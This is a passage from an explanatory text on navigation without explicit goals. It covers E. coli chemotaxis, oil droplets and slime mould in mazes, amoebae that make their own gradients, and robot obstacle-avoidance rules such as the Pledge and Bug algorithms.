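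In 1997 Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler argued from a model of this kind that adaptation should work whatever the exact amounts of the proteins. Uri Alon and colleagues tested this in 1999 by changing those amounts in living cells. The resting rate of tumbling and the time needed to adapt changed a great deal, but the cells still returned to the tumbling rate they had before the dose. Likewise, in the equation, if the cell makes twice as much CheR, *A* settles at about 0.40 instead of 0.33 and returns to 0.40 after every dose.

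The activity settles at one third because two reactions run at the same speed there. No molecule in the cell stores that number, but the enzymes behave as though something were comparing the activity with a stored value, much like the heating element that gives out less heat as it warms.

The activity that returns to its old level controls the tumbling rate and has nothing to do with where the cell is. Cells in evenly spread weak aspartate and evenly spread strong aspartate end up tumbling at the same rate. The only difference is that the cell in strong aspartate carries more methyl groups, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the concentration. These methyl groups are the cell's memory of the concentration it has just been in. If an experimenter could add a few methyl groups to the receptors, the cell would tumble more often for some seconds, CheB would remove the extra groups, and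 the cell would go on climbing towards the same place as before.

Climbing depends on adaptation lagging behind the change in concentration. In the heated room, if the outside temperature fell steadily by one degree an hour, the integral controller would keep the room at 19.5 degrees instead of 20, because the stored number would always lag behind the value needed. Similarly, while a cell swims steadily up a gradient, its CheA stays a little less active than usual, so it tumbles less. If adaptation were instant, tumbling would never fall below its resting rate and the cell would not climb.

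Adaptation isn't always exact. Dufour and colleagues report that cells return at least 80 per cent of the way to baseline for many attractants at everyday concentrations, but not when an attractant saturates the receptors. Micali and colleagues note that adaptation is accurate for aspartate but not for serine.

### How fast a cell drifts

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose a cell swims at 20 micrometres per second along a line, with runs of 1.2 seconds up the gradient and 0.8 seconds down it, and tumbles that last 0.1 seconds. One run each way takes it 24 micrometres up and 16 micrometres down, a gain of 8 micrometres. With the two tumbles, this takes 2.2 seconds, so the cell drifts up the gradient at about 3.6 micrometres per second. In general,

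*V* = *v*(*t*₊ − *t*₋) / (*t*₊ + *t*₋ + 2*t*ₜ)

where *v* is the swimming speed, *t*₊ and *t*₋ are the average times of runs up and down, and *t*ₜ is the time of a tumble. Dufour and colleagues use the same formula, divided by the number of dimensions in which the cell can swim. In three dimensions, the example gives about 1.2 micrometres per second.

Moving along a line, the cell takes about four and a half minutes to climb a millimetre that it could swim in 50 seconds, and it spends 40 per cent of its swimming time going the wrong way. But it will climb from anywhere in the gradient. If a jet of water spins it round, it recovers without any special correction, because a spin has much the same effect as a tumble, and the cell tumbles nearly once a second.

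The rule fails in steep gradients. Micali and colleagues simulated cells that swam at an average of 11.8 micrometres per second and found that their drift never exceeded about 3.3 micrometres per second, however steep the gradient. When the concentration rises very fast, CheA switches off completely and the cell stops tumbling. Collisions with water molecules then gradually turn it off course, and it can't correct its heading without a tumble. Dufour and colleagues describe how this can trap a cell, because climbing faster makes the concentration rise faster, which strengthens the signal that suppresses tumbling. In real cells the motors also adapt a little, which helps.

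The simulated cells of Micali and colleagues also got stuck around one concentration. Each receptor had room for eight methyl groups. At a very high concentration of attractant, the receptors filled up and adaptation stopped. Cells that swam into even higher concentrations ran without tumbling until random turning brought them back to where they could adapt again. They therefore hovered around a concentration that no part of the cell represented and that was unrelated to the amount of food. Without random turning in the simulation, the cells no longer collected there.

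### Measuring persistence and plasticity

Lee and McShea turned persistence and plasticity into numbers and tried them out on *E. coli*. Their measure of persistence is

*P* = (*G*/*N* − *R*) / (1 − *R*)

where *N* is the number of moves a system makes, *G* is the number that bring it closer to the goal, and *R* is the share that would do so by chance. A system that always gets closer scores 1, and one that wanders at random scores 0. For plasticity, they plot the length of the path to the goal against the starting distance, fit a straight line with slope *S*, and take

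*Q* = 1/*S*

A system that always goes straight to the goal has a slope of 1 and scores 1. If each extra unit of distance adds two units of path, the score is 0.5.

The bacterial data came from experiments by Micali and colleagues, who let cells swim in a narrow channel with a fixed concentration of attractant at one end and none at the other. Lee and McShea recorded each cell's position along the channel every half second, divided the channel into bands, and counted moves up and down the gradient in each. In one band, 13,748 of 26,303 moves went up, which is 52.3 per cent. Chance would give 50 per cent, so *P* is 0.045. In most of the bands, *P* was about 0.04.

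In the example on a line, this tiny bias corresponds to runs of 1.04 seconds up and 0.96 seconds down, and a drift of about 0.7 micrometres per second. In ten seconds, a cell would make, on average, 10.4 half-second moves up and 9.6 down, so nobody could tell from a short film of one cell that it was climbing.

To measure plasticity, Lee and McShea treated a line across the channel as the goal. They first placed it at position 300, on a scale that runs from 0, where the attractant is strongest, to 1,022, where it is weakest. Among cells that started within 100 units of the line and reached it, the slope was 1.40, which gives a plasticity of 0.714. With the line at position 100, the slope was 1.99 and the plasticity 0.502.

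They then asked a person to find a heat source hidden under a metal plate by moving one finger from point to point on a 17 by 9 grid, starting from the centre. They repeated this 40 times with the source in different places. The chance level *R* varied here, because the edges of the grid limit the possible moves. Between one and two units from the source, 89 of 136 moves (65.4 per cent) brought the finger closer, against 37.9 per cent expected by chance, so persistence *P* is 0.44. Persistence ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 at distances up to about twelve units. The slope of the path lengths was 5.67, so plasticity was only 0.176.

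| | Persistence | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* in a gradient of attractant | about 0.04 in most of the channel | 0.714 and 0.502 |
| Person looking for heat by touch | 0.08 to 0.47 | 0.176 |

In the table, the person is more persistent and the bacterium up to four times as plastic, but Lee and McShea warn against ranking them because the two set-ups were so different. One difference is that the bacteria could sense the attractant wherever they were, whereas the person felt no heat until the finger was on average 3.9 units from the source, so much of the person's path was a search without a cue.

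One system can score high on persistence and low on plasticity while another does the opposite, so the two properties are at least partly separate. The scores also depend on the goal the experimenter chooses. Position 300 produced the highest plasticity score, although Lee and McShea say they chose it arbitrarily and the cells swim straight across it without stopping.

That score also leaves out the cells that never reached the line during filming. Lee and McShea see no reason why this should bias the slope, but it probably does. A cell with no directional bias that happened to be swimming towards the line could cross it by a short path, while one that wandered off would be left out of the sample. Persistence avoids this problem because a cell with no directional bias scores zero. But persistence is very low for a bacterium that reliably climbs the gradient in the end, while a stone dropped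 down a well scores 1 on both measures.

### Getting past obstacles

In soil or mucus, bacteria repeatedly run into obstacles. Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal chemotactic navigation in disordered landscapes*, studied *E. coli* in agar gel, where the pores are small enough to stop a swimming cell. In earlier models, cells escaped such traps by tumbling. To test this, the researchers attached a fluorescent dye to the flagella and trained an image-recognition program to tell bundled flagella from split ones. A motionless cell is tumbling if its flagella are split and stuck if they are bundled.

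Stuck cells mostly got free without tumbling and kept going in the same direction, whereas after a tumble the next run could go almost any way. Bai and colleagues conclude that the gel gives way or that the cells slip past it without turning much. This isn't a detour in Köhler's sense, because his dog could have got through the same way, with her nose against the wire, if the wire had eventually bent.

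Bai and colleagues put bacteria in the middle of plates of agar gel, where the cells ate the nutrients around them and so created a gradient that drew them outwards. Every day the researchers moved some cells from the leading edge to a fresh plate. After 40 rounds, or about 500 generations, the populations spread faster but did not grow faster. Those that had evolved in denser gel had shorter runs between tumbles.

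Their explanation is that a trap ends a run no matter which way the cell is going, while the timing of tumbles depends on the gradient. If a cell's natural runs are much longer than the gaps between traps, traps end nearly all of them and the cell has little chance to favour one direction. If its runs are very short, it hardly gets anywhere. In their simplest model, the best average run time is

*τ* = *τ*ₐ √(*τ*ₜ / (*τ*ₐ + *τ*ₛ))

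where *τ*ₐ is the average running time between traps, *τ*ₜ the length of a tumble and *τ*ₛ the time a cell stays stuck. With 2 seconds between traps, 0.5 seconds in each and tumbles of 0.1 seconds, the best run time is 0.4 seconds. If the cell hits a trap every second instead, it is about 0.26 seconds.

A solid wall is a harder test than gel if it is U-shaped, with its closed end pointing up the gradient, and lets the attractant through but not the cells. A bacterium that swims in must go back down the gradient to get out. Its random motion has a diffusion coefficient of about 500 square micrometres per second, a typical measured value. If the cells also drift up the gradient at 3.6 micrometres per second, then once their distribution is steady, the closed end will be more crowded than the mouth by a factor of e^(3.6*L*/500), where *L* is the depth of the U in micrometres. This factor is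 about 2 for a pocket 100 micrometres deep, so cells leave easily, but more than 1,300 for one a millimetre deep, so hardly any get out.

With the weaker drift of 0.7 micrometres per second, the factor for the deep pocket is only about 4. So the bacterium gets out of pockets by swimming the wrong way often enough, and the better it climbs, the more easily a wall holds it. Whether it passes a detour test depends on the size of the obstacle and the steepness of the gradient. (If the wall blocks the attractant too, the attractant spreads round the ends, and the gradient itself leads the cell out, as it can in a maze.)

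Even without walls, the attractant may be patchy, with small local peaks on the way up. Gosztolai and Barahona (2020) simulated cells in such surroundings in *Cellular memory enhances bacterial chemotactic navigation in rugged environments*. When the bumps were about as long as a run, the cells climbed faster than predicted by a standard model in which cells follow the local slope. Their short memory let them use the similarity between concentrations at nearby places. This makes the rule more robust than it looks, but cells still can't store a route in a few seconds of memory.

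### How much the cell senses

Climbing in this way takes very little information. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues measured how much a cell gets in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (2024; published in *Nature Physics* in 2026). They had already shown that the signal that matters for climbing is the current rate of change of the logarithm of the concentration. In a gradient about a centimetre long, a typical cell gets about 0.01 bits per second about this signal, or the answer to one yes-or-no question every 100 seconds, during which it makes about 90 runs.

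Part of the difficulty is that molecules reach the cell at random. With aspartate at one micromolar (a millionth of a mole per litre), about 120,000 molecules reach the cell's sensor every second. If the cell swims up a centimetre-long gradient for one second, it moves 20 micrometres and the concentration rises by 0.2 per cent, so about 240 more molecules should arrive in the next second. But chance alone makes the number vary by about 350. Even a cell that counted every molecule couldn't be sure after one run that it was going up.

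Howard Berg and Edward Purcell, who worked out this limit in 1977, thought bacteria came close to it. To check, Mattingly and colleagues held single cells still, gave them small steps of aspartate, and followed the activity of CheA with fluorescent labels. In shallow gradients, CheA's activity carried at least a hundred times less information than the arriving molecules did. Most of the loss came from random fluctuations in the cell's signalling. In steeper gradients, the cell gets up to about a tenth of the available information, because even a poor sensor can detect a steep slope.

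Earlier work by the same group found that *E. coli* climbs almost as fast as any cell could with the little information it gets. Endres reports that, in simulations, an ideal cell that used every arriving molecule drifted only a few times faster. He suggests that bacteria may not need to do better, and cites an argument that they are generalists whose response guarantees a reasonable intake of attractant in any surroundings. Mattingly and colleagues add that a more accurate sensor might use too much energy or conflict with other tasks, such as staying at a peak.

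### What an experimenter can move

The attractant in the channel that Lee and McShea studied was methylaspartate (MeAsp), which resembles aspartate and binds to Tar. *E. coli* can't use MeAsp as food, but the cells still climb towards it. This is a cue shift, like moving a lamp to see whether plankton follow it, because it separates the signal from the benefit. It shows that the cells follow whatever binds to their receptors. Someone who had only seen them swim towards aspartate could have wrongly concluded that food was steering them.

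Cells gather at an intermediate acidity, approaching it from both sides. The receptors Tar and Tsr respond to acidity in opposite ways. Cells without Tar avoid acid, and cells without Tsr are drawn to it even at pH 5, according to *Collective responses of bacteria to a local source of conflicting effectors*. Ordinary cells have both receptors and gather where the two responses cancel. The title of Yang and Sourjik (2012), *Opposite responses by different chemoreceptors set a tunable preference point*, suggests that this point can move. Hu and Tu (2014), in *Behaviors and Strategies of Bacterial Navigation in Chemical and Nonchemical Gradients*, calculated that the preferred pH shifts with the logarithm of the ratio of Tar to Tsr, so each doubling of the ratio moves it by the same amount towards acid.

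So two cells in the same acidity gradient can head for different places because their ratios of receptors differ. That is close to a target shift, and anyone who could control only this ratio could send the cells to a chosen pH. But the ratio is more like the power knob on the constant heater than a target that the cell compares with the acidity outside. It is the relative strength of two opposing pushes, and changing it also changes how strongly the cell responds to aspartate and serine, which a target shift wouldn't change.

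The difference is clearer with temperature. In *Mechanism of bidirectional thermotaxis in Escherichia coli*, Paulick, Jakovljevic and colleagues (2017) raised the temperature around cells in steps of 3 degrees between 21 and 42 °C and measured the response of CheA. In plain buffer, the cells responded to warming as they would to an attractant at every temperature tested, though more weakly above 30 °C, so these cells have no preferred temperature and head for the warm end. With serine but no aspartate in the liquid, the cells sought warmth at low temperatures and avoided it at high ones. In a channel that ran from 23.5 to 41.5 °C, they gathered at a point in between.

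Both receptors respond to warmth as an attractant when they have few methyl groups and as a repellent when they have many. When serine binds to Tsr, adaptation adds methyl groups to that receptor until it responds to warmth as a repellent, while Tar still responds to warmth as an attractant. In Paulick and colleagues' model, the bacteria have a preferred temperature because Tsr adapts imperfectly. Tsr is nearly full of methyl groups and can't adapt properly as the temperature rises, so the balance tips from warmth to cold at an intermediate temperature. If both receptors adapted perfectly, their changes in methylation would cancel, and whichever response was stronger would stay stronger.

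Cells with only Tar or only Tsr never switched from one response to the other as the temperature rose. This counts against Hu and Tu's earlier model, in which Tar alone could produce a preferred temperature. The ratio of the two receptors also matters. With serine present, cells from a sparse culture, which have relatively more Tsr, switched to avoiding warmth at a lower temperature, while cells from a dense culture didn't switch at all.

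When serine is present, *E. coli* cells in a temperature gradient gather at a temperature that seems useful to them. Serine slows their growth in the heat, and Paulick and colleagues found that it delayed growth least at about 30 °C, roughly where the cells gather. But when the researchers left the serine out, cells in the same gradient no longer gathered at that point, which suggests that the bacterium does not simply store its best temperature and swim towards it.

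## Oil droplets and slime mould in mazes

A bacterium has receptors, enzymes and a few seconds of memory, but a deep enough pocket can still trap it. Lagzi, Soh and colleagues (2010) reported in *Maze Solving by Chemotactic Droplets* that oil droplets, which have none of these, found the shortest path through a maze.

The maze was about the size of a postage stamp, with channels 1.4 millimetres wide. The experimenters filled it with an alkaline solution of potassium hydroxide and put a lump of gel soaked in hydrochloric acid at the exit. According to Andrew Adamatzky's review *Physical maze solvers* (2016), a gradient of acidity took about 40 seconds to form. They then placed a one-microlitre droplet at the entrance. It was made of mineral oil or the solvent dichloromethane, mixed with red dye and a weak fatty acid. The droplets took about a minute to reach the acid. One of them went the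 wrong way twice and corrected its course, according to Neatorama's *Humans and rats can traverse a maze* (2010), a blog post about the experiment.

The droplet moves because of surface tension. Its fatty acid leaks out and collects at the surface of the liquid. In alkaline liquid, most of the fatty acid molecules lose a hydrogen ion and then lower the surface tension, as soap does. Nearer the acid, more of them keep the ion and the tension stays higher. Suzuno, Ueyama and colleagues (2017), in *Marangoni Flow Driven Maze Solving*, explain that this difference in tension between the droplet's two sides moves it towards the acid. The surrounding liquid also flows along its surface from low tension to high, which is called *Marangoni flow*.

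The droplet gets round a dozen walls to reach its end state and recovers from wrong turnings on the way. In an announcement, *Oil droplets can navigate complex maze* (2010), the American Chemical Society noted that scientists commonly use mazes to test intelligence and suggested the name "chemo-rats" for the droplets.

### Who solves the maze

Adamatzky (2018), in *Maze solvers demystified and some other thoughts*, divides maze solving into mapping and tracing. For example, a method that C. Y. Lee published in 1961 first maps the maze by labelling the open squares next to the exit 1, their unlabelled open neighbours 2, and so on until the numbers fill the maze. It then traces a path from any square by repeatedly stepping to a neighbour with a lower number. The labelling takes account of every wall, so the tracing only requires comparing adjacent squares.

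In the droplet's maze, the spreading acid labels the paths, and the droplet only has to follow the labels. Experiments without a droplet show this more clearly. In *Maze Solving Using Fatty Acid Chemistry*, Suzuno, Ueyama and colleagues (2014) mixed the fatty acid into the alkaline liquid from the start and put a pinch of dye powder at the entrance. The flow carried the floating powder along the shortest path in about ten seconds and along all the other paths within a minute. Some of it went into dead ends, perhaps because the liquid had some momentum. Adamatzky also describes a maze that Masakazu Matsumoto built from Lego, in which milk traced the shortest path through water.

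The droplet or organism tracing the path must also respond to the map. When Adamatzky put young leeches in a water-filled maze with fresh blood as the target, they were not attracted to it from more than 5 centimetres away.

The review *Droplets* compares a droplet that moves only because somebody has imposed a gradient on it to a ball rolling down a hill. Lagzi's droplets are a little more complicated, because they supply the fatty acid that lowers the surface tension, but like the ball they get their direction from outside. Unlike the slope of the marble's bowl, the gradient they follow goes round corners.

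### Why the gradient leads round walls

Following a gradient might not work in a maze. On an ordinary hillside, someone who always walks uphill may end up on a small hump far below the summit. Gradient following could fail in the same way if the concentration of a spreading chemical can have similar humps.

Let *c* be the concentration at a point (*x*, *y*) of the maze. If the chemical spreads only by diffusion, then

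∂*c*/∂*t* = *D*(∂²*c*/∂*x*² + ∂²*c*/∂*y*²)

where *D* is a constant that says how fast it spreads. The bracket compares the point with its surroundings. It is positive if the concentration close by is on average higher than at the point itself, and negative if it is lower. In a steady state nothing changes, so the bracket is zero, and the concentration at every point equals the average close around it. A hump would be higher than everything around it, so there can't be one. In terms of molecules, a hump would lose them to all its neighbours and get none back, and it would sink.

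Sealed walls don't change this, because no molecules pass through them to supply a spot beside the wall. Only the source, where new molecules enter, can stay more concentrated than its surroundings. The same is true while the chemical is still spreading from a steady source into an empty maze, because the concentration is then rising everywhere, and a peak away from the source would have to be falling. Something that always moves toward higher concentration can therefore come to rest only at the source or at a few balanced points, from which any small nudge will dislodge it.

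Suppose a droplet sits inside a U-shaped wall whose closed end lies between it and the source. The chemical can enter the U only through the mouth, so within the U it is strongest there. A droplet moving up the concentration gradient therefore leaves the U, moving away from the source at first, and then goes round the end of the wall. An observer who could see the wall but not the chemical might think the droplet had moved away from its goal in order to reach it.

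The gradient also tends to favour short routes. If two corridors of equal width, one 20 millimetres long and the other 60, connect the entrance at concentration 0 to the source at concentration 1, the concentration rises by 0.05 per millimetre along the short corridor and by about 0.017 along the long one. A droplet that follows the steeper slope therefore takes the shorter route. In a dead end the concentration is uniform, so there is no gradient to draw the droplet in.

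But the steepest slope doesn't always lead along the shortest route. Suppose one corridor runs 30 millimetres to the source, and another runs 10 millimetres and then splits into three, each of which reaches the source after a further 24. The slope is 0.033 per millimetre at the start of the first corridor and 0.056 at the start of the second, because three corridors supply the second, so the droplet will take the 34-millimetre route instead of the 30-millimetre one. Suzuno and colleagues say that their method doesn't guarantee the geometrically shortest path, since the resistance of the fluid and the size of the system also matter. In a channel network copied from the streets of central Budapest, the third-shortest route appeared neither in the experiment nor in their calculation.

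The calculation also leaves out the flow in the real maze, which stirs the liquid while the acid spreads. The gradient lasts only if acid leaves the maze or is used up. Otherwise, the whole maze would become equally acidic and the droplet would have no gradient to follow.

### Walls that leak

The argument fails if the chemical can pass through the wall, as it did through the walls of the pocket that held the bacteria. Following the gradient uphill then leads into the closed end.

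Khan, Gardi and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Rolling Active Magnetic Emulsions*, compared the two kinds of wall. Their oil droplets are placed in water containing surfactant, a soap-like substance that slowly dissolves them, and swim towards higher concentrations of it. The researchers put the droplets at one side of a small chamber and surfactant crystals at the other. With solid walls between, the two leading droplets took the shortest way out. The researchers then replaced the walls with rows of pillars 10 micrometres apart, without changing the rest of the layout. Surfactant could get through the gaps, but the droplets, 20 to 80 micrometres wide, could not. All four leading droplets went to the pillars nearest the surfactant and stuck there, occasionally shifting to the next pillar, until they dissolved.

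Six droplets is a small sample, but they behaved as the theory predicts, and one further result supports it. When the surfactant was equally concentrated throughout the chamber with the pillars, the leading droplet got out after some wandering, so the gradient had been holding the droplets in.

### Slime mould in a U-shaped trap

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with many nuclei. It can spread over hundreds of square centimetres and moves by pushing out lobes towards food. It became famous in 2000, when Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues let it fill a maze with food at two points. It withdrew from the dead ends and longer routes until a single tube joined the food along the shortest path. The cell already filled the maze before it withdrew, so it didn't have to find a way round anything.

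Reid, Latty and colleagues (2012), in *Slime mold uses an externalized spatial “memory” to navigate in complex environments*, gave slime mould a problem that robot builders use, a U-shaped trap with the goal behind the closed end. They made the trap from a thin sheet of clear acetate plastic and laid it on agar jelly. The mould won't cross dry plastic, but sugar diffuses freely through the agar underneath, so a mould that only climbed the sugar gradient would end up against the closed end. The same kind of leak made the droplets fail.

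The researchers suspected that the mould was also responding to the mat of clear, non-living slime it leaves behind as it creeps. To test this, they let moulds choose between the arms of a Y-shaped maze with identical food at both ends. One arm was clean agar and the other had slime on it from an earlier mould of the same culture. Of 40 moulds, 39 took the clean arm. When both arms had slime, the moulds chose each about equally often, so slime deters them but doesn't stop them from crossing it.

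In the trap test, half the dishes had clean agar. In the other half, another piece of mould had crawled over the agar for two days and coated it, so that the test mould's own trail could not stand out. Each mould had 120 hours to reach the sugar. As a control, the researchers tested both kinds of agar without a trap.

| Moulds that reached the sugar | Clean agar | Slimed agar |
|---|---|---|
| With the U-shaped trap | 23 of 24 (96%) | 8 of 24 (33%) |
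| Without the trap | 12 of 13 | 15 of 16 |

The control tested whether the coating might have hidden the sugar or slowed the mould down. Without the trap, moulds on slimed agar reached the sugar about as fast as those on unslimed agar, and by paths about as long. With the trap, they moved at the same speed as the others, and their difficulty was specific to getting out. They stayed in the trap longer and spent almost ten times as long on ground they had already covered.

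An avoided trail can work as a memory, as an example with four squares in a row shows. Square 0 is outside a trap, square 1 is just inside its mouth, and square 3 is its closed end. The sugar on each square equals its number. A creature starts on square 1 and always moves to the neighbouring square with the most sugar. It goes to 2 and then 3, has to step back to 2, and keeps moving between 2 and 3 forever.

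Now it leaves a mark on each square it occupies, including the first, and each mark lowers that square's value by one point. In a tie it takes the square with fewer marks. It visits squares 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and gets out in nine moves. The marks also keep it from going straight back to square 1, which is now worth −1. If the floor were already covered in marks, so that a new one made no difference, it would shuttle between squares 2 and 3 again.

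The slime mould follows the same rule throughout and stores nothing itself. The record of where it has been is on the agar. Reid and colleagues call this an externalised memory, an idea they took from robotics. A robot that reacts only to its immediate surroundings can get stuck in a dead end that engineers call a box canyon. Balch and Arkin (1993) solved this by giving the robot a small memory of the places it had just visited and a tendency to avoid them. This strategy, which they called "avoiding the past", gave promising results in simulation and on real robots. The mould's record on the agar serves the same purpose as the record in the robot's computer.

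Khan's oil droplets also leave a trail as they dissolve, made of used surfactant that repels other droplets. Khan and colleagues think the build-up of this waste around the pillars drove one later droplet out of the trap. This is the slime mould's mechanism in a non-living system, though a single escape is weak evidence.

The mould's trail shows where it has been, but not in what order, or where the food is. *Thoughts from the forest floor* (Reid, 2023), a review of slime mould research, describes a follow-up by Smith-Ferguson and colleagues in which the trail helped moulds in open mazes and in simple ones with walls, but not in complex ones with long dead ends. A mould that had taken a wrong turning needed to go back the way it came, but its own slime discouraged it. An animal that knew where the food was, and knew that the corridor was a dead end, would turn round.

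The slime mould passes a detour test that a pure gradient-follower fails, using a fixed feedback rule and two cues, sugar and slime. Reid and colleagues coated the agar to interfere with the slime cue while leaving the sugar cue alone, so the experiment separates the effect of the slime from that of the sugar. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the mould has an explicit target.

### Cells that make their own gradient

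In the mazes described so far, the cue spread through the corridors from a source at the exit. Tweedy, Thomason and colleagues (2020), in *Seeing around corners*, started with the attractant equally concentrated everywhere, so at first no gradient led to the exit. They used *Dictyostelium*, a soil amoeba that crawls towards a small molecule called cAMP and also breaks it down with an enzyme on its surface. Cells crowded at the entrance soon use up the cAMP around them. This leaves more ahead than behind, so they move forward, breaking down more as they go.

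At a junction, one branch leads to a large reservoir of cAMP and the other is a dead end. Both start full of cAMP. As the cells approach, cAMP diffuses towards them out of both branches, but the dead end has no fresh supply and may be nearly empty by the time they arrive. The cells then follow the stronger supply into the branch that leads to the reservoir, and most never enter the dead end.

Diffusion takes about four times as long to empty a corridor that is twice as long, so more cells should enter long dead ends. In simulations, fewer than 10 per cent of cells entered dead ends shorter than 250 micrometres, and about 40 per cent entered those longer than 600. Real cells behaved similarly in mazes of the same design. When the researchers swapped cAMP for a version that the enzyme can't break down, the cells made almost no progress.

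Mouse pancreatic cancer cells also solved the mazes, following a different attractant that they break down. They took about two days, compared with two hours for the amoebae, but chose paths about as well. This was surprising because slower cells give the dead ends more time to empty of attractant, so they should choose better. However, the cancer cells' attractant spreads about ten times more slowly than cAMP, which roughly cancels the advantage.

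In Adamatzky's terms, these cells help to draw the map that they trace. Each cell only compares the attractant at its front with the attractant at its rear, yet the cells get information about corridors they haven't visited. This makes the result look like foresight, and the researchers describe the cells as in effect seeing around corners.

The researchers showed this with mazes designed to mislead the cells. In one, the cells crawled 150 micrometres to a junction, where a 150-micrometre side branch led to a small well of attractant and the main path continued for about 650 micrometres to the big reservoir. If the cells keep the concentration at the junction close to zero, the slope towards the small well is more than four times as steep as the slope towards the reservoir. The cells turned towards the well, and most had not corrected the mistake after an hour. The researchers call this a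 chemotactic mirage. It disappeared when the approach and the side branch were both 600 micrometres long, and the cells headed for the reservoir. The argument that there are no false peaks assumed a single source of attractant, but the small well adds another.

### What a barrier should block

A barrier tests more than gradient-following only if it blocks the body without changing how the cue spreads. Reid's acetate barrier does this, but sealed maze walls do not. Reid makes this point about an earlier experiment, in which Adamatzky put slime mould in a circular maze with food at the centre. The walls went down through the agar, so the food's chemicals could spread only along the channels. Reid is not surprised that the mould followed the chemicals by the shortest path.

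By this standard Köhler's wire fence was a better barrier than a solid one, because the dog could see and smell the food through it. She failed when the food lay right behind the wire, perhaps because the pull towards it was strongest there.

An experimenter can check how the cue spreads instead of assuming it. Khan and colleagues added a fluorescent dye that travels with the surfactant, which let them see the surfactant leaking between the pillars. The cue should be stronger at the closed end of the trap than at its mouth. The trap must also be deep enough that the subject can't escape by random movement, as bacteria do from shallow pockets. If the subject destroys the cue as it moves, as Tweedy's cells do, the experimenter needs a version it can't destroy, because otherwise the subject may reshape the cue even when the barrier doesn't.

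A subject that escapes such a trap has done more than climb a gradient, but it may still be relying on marks it left on the way. Many ants lay scent trails, for instance, so a detour test on them should include Reid's control, in which the scent covers the whole floor before the trial begins.

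## Wall-following robots

The slime mould escaped its U-shaped trap with the help of a trail on the agar. A robot can keep its records in memory instead, and because somebody wrote its program, we can list exactly what it stores, so robots are useful for checking what behavioural tests detect. The five kinds of rule below steer a robot among obstacles it can sense only by touch or at close range.

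### A hand on the wall

The simplest rule for a maze needs no memory:

1. Put your left hand on a wall and walk forward.
2. If a wall blocks the way, turn right and carry on along it.
3. If the wall on your left ends, turn left round its end.

Suppose a maze has one exit, every wall connects to the outer wall, directly or through other walls, and the walls don't seal the walker in. A line painted along the walls at hand height, around every corner and loose end, would then form a single closed loop. The loop would run along the walls inside, out through the exit, around the outside of the maze and back in on the other side of the opening. A walker who keeps a hand on the line must therefore reach the exit before completing one circuit.

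A wall-following robot that first touches a freestanding pillar will circle it forever, because the pillar's surface doesn't connect to any other wall and the rule keeps no record of where the robot has been.

In 1977 the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* announced a competition for small maze-running robots, or micromice, which took place in New York in 1979. According to Birmingham City University, the organisers received 6,000 entries, 15 robots competed, and the winner was a "dumb wall follower" named Moonlight Flash. An article from the time on the website Robots and Systems says the early designs were ambitious, but the builders had unexpected trouble fitting intelligence into such small machines.

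In *Alternative robotics*, John Billingsley (1985), who organised the European contest, recalls that some people tried to outlaw the wall-follower. He blamed the rules instead. He put the target in the centre of the maze and surrounded it with closed routes, so that wall-followers could go round for ever. He also announced the maze's size and the target's coordinates, which a robot could store.

### Counting turns

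The Pledge algorithm deals with the pillar by storing a heading, say north, and a count of how far the robot has turned:

1. Drive north until you hit a wall.
2. Turn left until the wall is on your right, and follow it. Keep a running total of your turning, with left turns positive and right turns negative.
3. When the total is back to zero, leave the wall and return to step 1.

A robot that hits the south face of the pillar turns left 90 degrees and follows the wall west. At the corner it turns right 90 degrees, which brings its total turning to zero, so it continues north past the pillar.

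The robot needs to track its total turning because a compass shows only its heading. After a full left turn, it faces north again, but its total is 360 degrees, so it keeps following the wall. If it left the wall whenever it faced north, it would repeat the same circuit of walls and open ground forever in some layouts.

Abelson and diSessa (1980), in *Turtle Geometry*, prove that the Pledge algorithm gets out of any finite maze that has an exit. They argue that it can fail only if the robot repeats some loop forever. Suppose this loop includes a drive north across open ground. The robot drives straight in the open and leaves each wall only when its running total of turns is zero, so its turns over the whole loop add up to zero. But going once around a loop that doesn't cross itself takes a total turn of 360 degrees, and they show how to smooth away any places where the robot's loop touches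 itself. The endless loop therefore can't include open ground and must run along a wall all the way.

When a robot circles the outside of a wall, keeping it on the right, its total falls by 360 degrees on every circuit, so the total reaches zero and the robot leaves. The robot can circle forever only if it is inside a closed wall, where there is no way out.

The Pledge algorithm cannot reliably reach a target in open ground, because the robot stores a direction but no location. A robot driving north may pass within one metre of the target and never turn back.

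### Leaving the wall as soon as possible

Suppose the robot stores the target's coordinates and always has its own. In Lumelsky and Stepanov (1986), in *Dynamic Path Planning for a Mobile Automaton with Limited Information*, the engineers Vladimir Lumelsky and Alexander Stepanov start with a rule that looks like common sense:

1. Drive straight towards the target.
2. If you hit an obstacle, turn left and follow its edge until the way towards the target is clear. Then return to step 1.

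This often works, but in one drawn scene the robot loops forever, and in another it travels away to infinity, although every obstacle is finite.

The U-shaped trap is enough to make this rule fail. Once the robot has followed the wall a little way back from the closed end, the way towards the target is clear again, so the rule steers it back into the trap.

Com1, a later version described in *A Comparative Study of Bug Algorithms for Robot Navigation* (McGuire, de Croon and Tuyls, 2018), solves this by also storing the distance to the target from the point where the robot last hit an obstacle. The robot may leave the wall only at a point closer to the target than that. If it hit the closed end directly in front of the target, every other place inside the trap is farther away, so it follows the wall out through the mouth and round the outside.

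### Bug1 and Bug2

Lumelsky and Stepanov wanted a guarantee that a robot with only a sense of touch would arrive whenever the target could be reached. They proved it for two rules, described in full in Lumelsky and Stepanov (1987), in *Path-Planning Strategies for a Point Mobile Automaton Moving Amidst Unknown Obstacles*. Bug1 is the more cautious of the two:

1. Drive straight towards the target until you reach it or hit an obstacle.
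2. Follow the obstacle's whole edge until you are back where you hit it, and store the point on the edge that was closest to the target.
3. Go to that closest point by the shorter way round, and return to step 1.

To find the shorter way, the robot also stores two distances along the edge, one from the hit point and one from the closest point so far. As LaValle (2020) points out, it can tell when it has gone all the way round without a marker on the ground, because its reading of where the target lies repeats.

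Bug1 never meets the same obstacle twice. It leaves each obstacle from the point closest to the target and drives straight at the target, so everything it hits afterwards is closer than any part of the obstacle it left. All the hits lie within a circle around the target whose radius is the starting distance. Lumelsky and Stepanov assume that any such circle intersects only finitely many obstacles, so the robot can meet only finitely many. If the straight line from the closest point leads into the same obstacle, a closed wall separates the robot from the target, and the robot stops and reports this.

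Bug2 uses an imaginary straight line from the start to the target:

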